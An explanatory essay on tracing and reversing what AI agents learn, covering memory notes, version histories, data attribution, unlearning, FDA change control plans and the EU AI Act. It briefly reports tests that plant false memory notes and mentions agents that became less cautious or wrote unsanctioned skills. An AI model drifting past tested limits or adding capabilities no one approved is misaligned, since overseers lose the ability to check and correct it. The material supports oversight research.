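Copilot's memory is designed to make a note's origin easy to check. GitHub (2026) explained in January that when an agent saves a fact about a repository (a project's code and its history), it also saves a reason and citations to particular lines of code. In GitHub's example, an agent notices that the same version number appears in three files and saves a note that the three must match, with the file and line for each.

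At the start of a session, the harness puts the most recent notes into the prompt. Before using a note, the agent is supposed to read the cited lines in the current code. If they support the note, the agent can save it again to renew its date. If they contradict it, the agent should save a corrected version.

GitHub tested this by planting notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents found the contradictions in every case but doesn't say how many cases there were. In A/B tests, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews was 77% with memory and 75% without. These gains show that memory made the tools more useful, but only the test with planted notes checked whether agents catch bad ones.

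A harder test would use a genuine citation for a claim that is too broad. The shop's note could cite the test system's settings file, where the value is 5. The check would pass even though the agent wrongly applied that value to the live system. After the release, the live settings file would also contain 5, so an agent could cite its own mistake as evidence. The citation to the test file would still help the investigator, who could open the file and immediately see that it belonged to the test system.

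GitHub deletes any stored fact that goes unused for 28 days, so an investigator would have limited time to examine it. An experimental setting, described in Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, keeps the notes in a file inside the repository instead. If developers commit that file, its history lasts as long as the code's.

### Version histories and their gaps

In Claude Managed Agents, every change to a note adds a version to its history, and only redaction can alter that version's content afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records the person, program or agent session that made the change. If a session made it, the version doesn't name the person who started the session, so the shop would have to keep that record itself. The session's transcript would show which notes the agent opened.

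Anthropic keeps recent versions of a current note but may delete older ones after 30 days. If agents had rewritten the connection note many times in five weeks, its original wording might be gone unless the shop had exported it. There is no restore button, so a developer rolls a note back by copying the old text into it.

Consolidating notes can lose the record of where they came from, even when nothing expires. A merged note needs links to all its sources, and Jayaram and colleagues report that IBM's software mishandled such records twice. One version rebuilt each merged note from a fixed list of fields and dropped everything else without warning, including the count of lessons behind the note. Another version counted some lessons twice. The team now automatically tests that the total count is the same before and after a merge.

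A well-documented lesson can still be wrong. Many of IBM's task records supported a rule to keep requesting pages of results until one had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. The team had to find and reword the rule by hand. The number of supporting records measured how often agents drew the lesson, which is weak evidence that it was true.

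### The same audit without a note to read

Now suppose the agent had learned the limit of 5 through training. That lesson might be stored in an adapter that belongs to the shop, or in weights that the agent's developer shares among all its customers.

| Question | Note | The shop's adapter | Shared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agent learn? | Read the note | Infer it from behaviour | Infer it from behaviour |
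| When? | Check the version history | Test saved adapters | Test saved checkpoints |
| From what? | Follow the links to its sources | Retrain without the suspected examples | Estimate |
| Who approved it? | The note's reviewer, if any | Nobody approved the lesson itself, only the adapter at most | Nobody approved the lesson itself, only the release |
| What else does a rollback remove? | Little, if the links are complete | The shop's later lessons | Everyone's later improvements |

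A company can audit an adapter if it planned ahead. CLaaS, the service that trains an adapter on live requests, discards each example after a fixed number of updates, so the company would need to keep its own copies of the examples, the training batches and every version of the adapter. Adapters are small enough to make this affordable.

The investigator could then test whether the middle version chose 5 connections, and keep halving the range. If the habit appeared once and stayed, about ten tests would find the update where it began and the 32 examples in that batch. But CLaaS trains on each example about ten times, so the habit may have built up over several updates.

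To confirm a suspected example, the investigator could repeat the training without it. At 5 to 10 seconds per update, a thousand updates take between 1.4 and 2.8 hours, so testing 500 examples one at a time would take at least a month. The result would still only approximate what would have happened without the example, because the repeated training reuses conversations with an agent that had already learned from it. An agent that hadn't would have given different answers and received different feedback.

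When all users share the same model weights, five weeks of releases at Cursor's pace produces 168 checkpoints. A binary search could find the checkpoint where the habit began in eight tests, but the update that produced that checkpoint used billions of tokens from many programmers, so it would still be hard to trace the habit to particular interactions.

### What data attribution can recover

Nobody would retrain a model of that size once for every suspect. Data attribution instead estimates how a model's output would change if its developer removed or reweighted a training example, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it. The best-known method, influence functions, uses this approximation:

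change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- q is the faulty output, z is the training example under suspicion, and n is the number of training examples.
- L is the model's error, which is low for q when the model considers "5 connections" likely.
- ∇L is the gradient of that error, with one number per weight.
- H, the Hessian, describes how each number in the gradient changes as each weight changes.

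A positive result means that without z the model would have been less likely to choose 5. H is the difficult part because it has an entry for every pair of weights. For an adapter on one matrix, with 131,072 weights, H has 17 billion entries. For Composer 2's 1.04 trillion weights, it has about 10²⁴.

Researchers therefore use approximations or answer a different question. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training text most similar to an output but doesn't try to estimate that text's causal effect on the output. This could lead the shop to old settings files with the value 5, but it wouldn't show that any of them influenced the output.

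Influence scores have a similar weakness. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a high score may reflect some other feature that the example and the output share, such as the layout of a settings file. Several studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that the scores can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight the data. High-scoring examples are best treated as possible causes that still need testing.

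A company investigating its own outage could try several methods of tracing the cause to training data and publish the answer that suits it best, a risk raised in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026). Outside investigators should ask the company to choose its method before it sees any results.

### Deleting a note and everything derived from it

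Deleting the shop's note won't undo the lesson if the agent has already used it elsewhere. A summary may repeat the number, a skill may include the step "set the limit to 5", and the live settings file contains it too.

Commercial chatbots have the same problem with personal facts. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, removed a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and asked Copilot to forget it, but Copilot later mentioned the fact because it was still in the chat history. With Google's Gemini, deleting every message that mentioned Paris left other replies that still revealed the user's location.

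In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, had the software summarise the conversation, and deleted the original message. Asking the agent one question then recovered the code about two thirds of the time, because the summary had copied the message word for word. The question never recovered the code from a matched agent that hadn't seen it. More worryingly, three models could rebuild a code from separately stored parts in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the software removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted message, but the software had a complete record of which summaries those were.

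Few systems keep such a record. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems and found that 70% to 94% of affected items stayed available after someone deleted, corrected or invalidated their source. Their own system first withdraws every affected item, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and returns only replacements that pass a test. For the shop, that would mean suspending the skill before anyone rewrites it. On a set of tool-use tasks, the system restored 45% of the repairable items after a correction and 22% after a deletion, so safe removal can mean that an agent loses much of what it had learned.

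The cost depends on how much text the agent reads when it writes a note. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, count everything in the model's context as a source, since any of it could have influenced the note. If a note has f source messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the chance that it survives is about:

(1 − p)ᶠ

When users delete 1% of messages, a note based on four messages has a 4% chance of being erased, and one based on 130 has a 73% chance. The measured losses were 3.8% for notes written from four-message windows and 73% for those written from whole sessions and earlier summaries. The shorter windows also led to better answers, so they seem a good default for any agent that may have to delete memories.

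Ameur and colleagues also encrypt each note with a key computed from the keys of its sources. Destroying one source's key makes everything derived from that source unreadable, even in forgotten backups. An attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 deleted secrets after ordinary deletion and none with this method. The method can't help if the user repeated the secret in another message, or if someone had already copied it elsewhere.

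### Going back to an earlier version

An adapter doesn't store the lesson as a separate item that the shop can delete. If the lesson entered at update 400 of 1,000, the shop can restore version 399 and retrain on the later good examples, which would take 50 to 100 minutes. Some of those examples may also contain the wrong limit, because the agent had already learned it when it produced them.

Restoring shared weights from five weeks ago would discard 168 updates for every customer. A rollback is also slow for an emergency, since OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. The shop's quickest remedy is a rule in the harness that rejects any live connection limit below, say, 100. This prevents another outage while the developer decides whether one faulty behavior justifies a rollback.

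### Removing one person's data from weights

A customer who wants their data out of a shared model can't wait for a convenient rollback. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data while preserving everything else. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the strict standard. If A is the training procedure, D all the data, F the part to forget and U the unlearning procedure, then exact unlearning requires:

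U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D without F)

The updated model must be statistically indistinguishable from one that never trained on F. Retraining from scratch achieves this but is very expensive, so most methods adjust the existing weights to lower a quantity such as:

J = b × (error on data to keep) − a × (error on data to forget)

Lowering J makes the model worse at reproducing the customer's data while keeping it good at the rest, and the positive numbers a and b set the balance between these two goals. But a model can learn to stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it.

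Recent tests suggest that models often retain knowledge they were supposed to have unlearned. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) found that knowledge that seemed gone when they asked a single question often came back when they asked the model to correct itself or continued the conversation. Stronger unlearning looked more robust, but often made the model's responses rigid instead of erasing the knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six algorithms on three models and found that removed facts could leak through questions that required several steps of reasoning.

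In a model that keeps learning, later training can also restore what an earlier step suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies this weakness and describes current methods as fragile. The developer would have to repeat the tests after later updates and delete the customer's data from logs, notes and replay buffers so that the model doesn't relearn it in the next update.

Proving that unlearning worked is also hard. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) applied proposed unlearning tests to a model properly retrained without the data, and the model failed the tests that had absolute pass marks. A company that promises deletion on request is therefore much safer keeping each customer's data in notes or a separate adapter, which it can delete outright.

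### Logs that outlast a deletion

The complete records that help the shop's investigator also preserve what a customer may want erased. Even the evidence for a note can be personal. GitHub, for example, supports a user's stored preferences with citations that may quote the user directly. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, a popular open-source memory system, copied the text of a deleted note into its history table. Other designs hide old notes from the agent but keep every revision for auditors, according to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026). This is ideal for rollback, but the old notes still exist. Some privacy statutes give people a right to erasure, while other rules require companies to keep logs.

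Redaction removes only some of the stored information. In Claude's memory stores, a developer can blank an old version's text and file name while keeping the record of who changed it and when. To redact the current version, the developer must first replace or delete it. The developer must also delete the session transcripts separately.

Redaction also removes the text's hash, a short fingerprint that software uses to check whether two texts match. A hash can reveal a short secret. Someone who guessed that a note read "Alice's door code is" followed by five digits could hash all 100,000 possibilities almost instantly and see which one matched.

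After redaction, an investigator can still see that a session changed a note and when, but can't tell whether the note caused an outage. The shop can avoid most of this conflict by storing facts about its code separately from facts about its customers. It could then keep the full history of the connection limit for years and delete a customer's notes and transcripts on request.

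## Approving changes in advance: medical device rules and the EU AI Act

Records and rollbacks help after something has gone wrong. A regulator can also decide in advance which changes a company may make and which tests each change must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI, using predetermined change control plans.

A company normally needs FDA's authorisation before it sells a medical device, and again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2019 FDA proposed letting companies submit plans for future changes for approval in advance, and Congress authorised these plans in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Under *§ 360e–4*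 of the U.S. Code, a change that is consistent with an approved plan needs no new submission.

The same law requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it. Makers who seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market must compare it with the version FDA reviewed, not one that has since changed under a plan. Otherwise, devices could get slightly worse with each comparison.

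### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, which FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps:

- **The planned changes.** The maker describes each one, how often it will happen, and whether software will apply it automatically or a person will decide. The maker also states whether every device will get the same update or each hospital its own.
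- **The method.** For each change, the maker explains where the data will come from, how it will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will release and monitor the update.
- **The effects.** The maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

FDA ordinarily reviews one particular θ in the update rule θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). When a manufacturer submits a plan for future changes, FDA also reviews f and the gate, so it doesn't need to review each new θ.

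FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device has to keep its intended use. FDA also asks makers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

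### An X-ray reader inside and outside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model on new data to catch more misplaced tubes and add support for more X-ray machines.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Retrained model catches more misplaced tubes and passes the planned tests | The maker can release it without a new submission |
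| Retrained model misses the target in the plan | The maker can't release it under the plan |
| Program works equally well with another X-ray machine | The maker can release it without a new submission |
| Program also detects pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse) | The maker needs a new submission |

The last change is outside the plan even though, in FDA's example, the new function is as accurate as the old one and the maker trained it on the same images. FDA has never reviewed what happens when this program misses a pneumothorax.

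FDA leaves the targets in this example blank, so suppose the original model catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan requires a clear improvement. The retrained model catches 90 out of 100 in a test. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 84%, below the original's 85%, and the model fails. If it catches 360 out of 400, the margin shrinks to about 3 points and the model passes. The maker also has to check for false alarms, because a program that flagged every X-ray would catch every misplaced tube.

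Frequent retraining makes it more likely that some model will pass such a test by luck. If a model that is no better than the original has a 5% chance of passing, a maker who tries 20 such models has a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, if the results are independent). A plan that allows many updates should limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images.

The maker also has to follow the method in its plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a company's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. When the company does so, it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it probably needs a new submission.

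The maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, retrained it under a plan that FDA had authorised along with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets, and the maker had to check that the update didn't perform worse for particular groups of patients.

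### Tested batches, so far

FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had acted, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* that most makers of AI devices don't use the plans. Dabek and colleagues called this a "missed opportunity", according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

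A plan can cover a device that doesn't learn continuously. Fibresolve is "locked", meaning that its model stays fixed between updates, and *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI, describes devices on the market as generally locked. FDA says it will also consider plans in which software applies changes automatically, and suggests that makers set firm boundaries for those changes. So far, though, almost all the experience with these plans seems to come from batches of changes that people tested before release. This is good evidence that a regulator can approve a retraining procedure in advance, but weak evidence that doing so would work for a model retrained every five hours, as Cursor's Composer was.

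Separate updates for each hospital would also require much more testing. If 200 hospitals each received their own update every month, the maker would need 2,400 sets of test results a year. Many hospitals wouldn't have enough cases of misplaced feeding tubes to give a precise result.

### How the EU AI Act treats systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar exception for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and programs that screen job applicants. The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

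Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

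*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description of future changes has to be. A maker could submit a full plan with numerical targets, or write only "We will retrain the model on new hospital data", which gives an assessor nothing to check. Medical device makers must also follow the EU's device law, whose rules on changes don't match the AI Act's definition. The cost of reassessment often leads them to sell a model that never changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would add change control plans to the device law, but only for changes that a maker can anticipate at the time of its application.

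Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a hiring program learns from managers' ratings of the people it recommends. If it wrongly stops recommending graduates of one college, it receives no more ratings of them that could correct the mistake. The provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any loops that remain, though the Act sets no numerical limit.

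Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a new risk or a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. The Act doesn't explicitly require them to save every version of an agent's notes, which an investigator would need to trace a bad lesson to its source.

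Article 72 also requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after release, to check whether the system still complies. Where relevant, this includes data on how the system interacts with other AI systems. Such monitoring can catch faults that incident reports miss. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in a model's accuracy, because such a decline isn't a reportable event.

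Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the amended text now sets the deadlines.

### Who is responsible for a later change

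The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These developers must keep their technical documentation up to date and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later training as part of the same model's life, so these duties continue through each update.

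A customer who trains the model further can become responsible for that modification. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a customer would have to train it on roughly 5 trillion more. Ten million tokens would be only 1/500,000 of that. Customers who train adapters will therefore almost never reach the threshold, and those who only add notes or skills can't, because that involves no training.

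Notes and skills can still affect who counts as the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25, a customer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. An employer that gives a general assistant a skill for ranking job applicants would probably take on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, but doesn't have to hand over documentation if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

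Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody decides to make the change. Suppose recruiters keep asking the assistant for help with applications, and it writes and saves the ranking skill itself. The provider never intended this use, and the employer never installed anything. Article 25 doesn't mention memory or skills that an agent writes. The employer seems the better candidate for responsibility, since it chose to use the assistant for hiring and can inspect the skill, but a provider that switches skill-writing on by default also has some control over the result. A contract could settle who reviews new skills, but it couldn't remove a duty the Act imposes.

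FDA holds the maker of the finished device responsible for evaluation, even if another company supplies the model. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. A supplier may change its model without the device maker's involvement, and changes to prompts, document retrieval or safety filters can also affect the device. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests that contracts may need to cover notice of model changes, control over versions and responsibility for any problems. FDA also asked whether model developers should be able to give it confidential information that device makers could cite in their applications, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

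### Could a company write a plan for a general agent?

The X-ray reader does one task, and experts can agree on whether a tube is in the right place. A general agent may draft contracts and repair databases, and its maker can't list everything it will learn. Even a single task can be hard to score when many answers would be acceptable. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how makers should set requirements for devices whose outputs vary and may keep changing. Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of how to test the devices.

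The best reply is that a plan can describe kinds of changes instead of listing individual lessons. FDA asks the maker of the X-ray reader to define the kind of change and the test it must pass, not to predict what the model will learn from each image. A bank's plan for a customer service agent might likewise let the agent save notes about customers' preferences and how to find documents, but not about refunds or permissions. Each batch of notes would have to pass a fixed set of tests, and the harness would block any action outside the agent's job.

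FDA's discussion paper suggests choosing the tests as examiners do when they license doctors, without covering every case a doctor might meet. The maker would test the finished device for general competencies, such as recognising an emergency, staying within its role and admitting uncertainty. An agent would also need to plan safely and stop for human approval before an irreversible step. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that the maker could then repeat the tests on a schedule and whenever the model or another important component changed. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) supports this approach and describes a plan as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome.

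This reply works for an agent with a limited job. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a medical product cleared in December 2025 that talks to patients through a language model but follows a fixed protocol. The maker can test whether it keeps to the protocol, however varied the conversations are.

Approving changes in advance is less convincing for a general-purpose agent. The X-ray reader won't start reporting pneumothorax unless its maker adds that function, so it's easy to see what the plan covers. A general-purpose agent can gain a new ability or become less cautious without anyone adding a function. If a plan had tested only coding skill, the less cautious coding agents in the misevolution experiments would have passed. Testing broader competencies would help, but someone still has to think of the right ones. A limit on how far the agent may drift from its tested version could catch some of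 the changes those tests miss.

FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. That is true, but patients or customers experience those failures first, so the trade makes sense only where the harm is small or reversible. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The discussion paper does not commit the agency to anything, as FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* makes clear.
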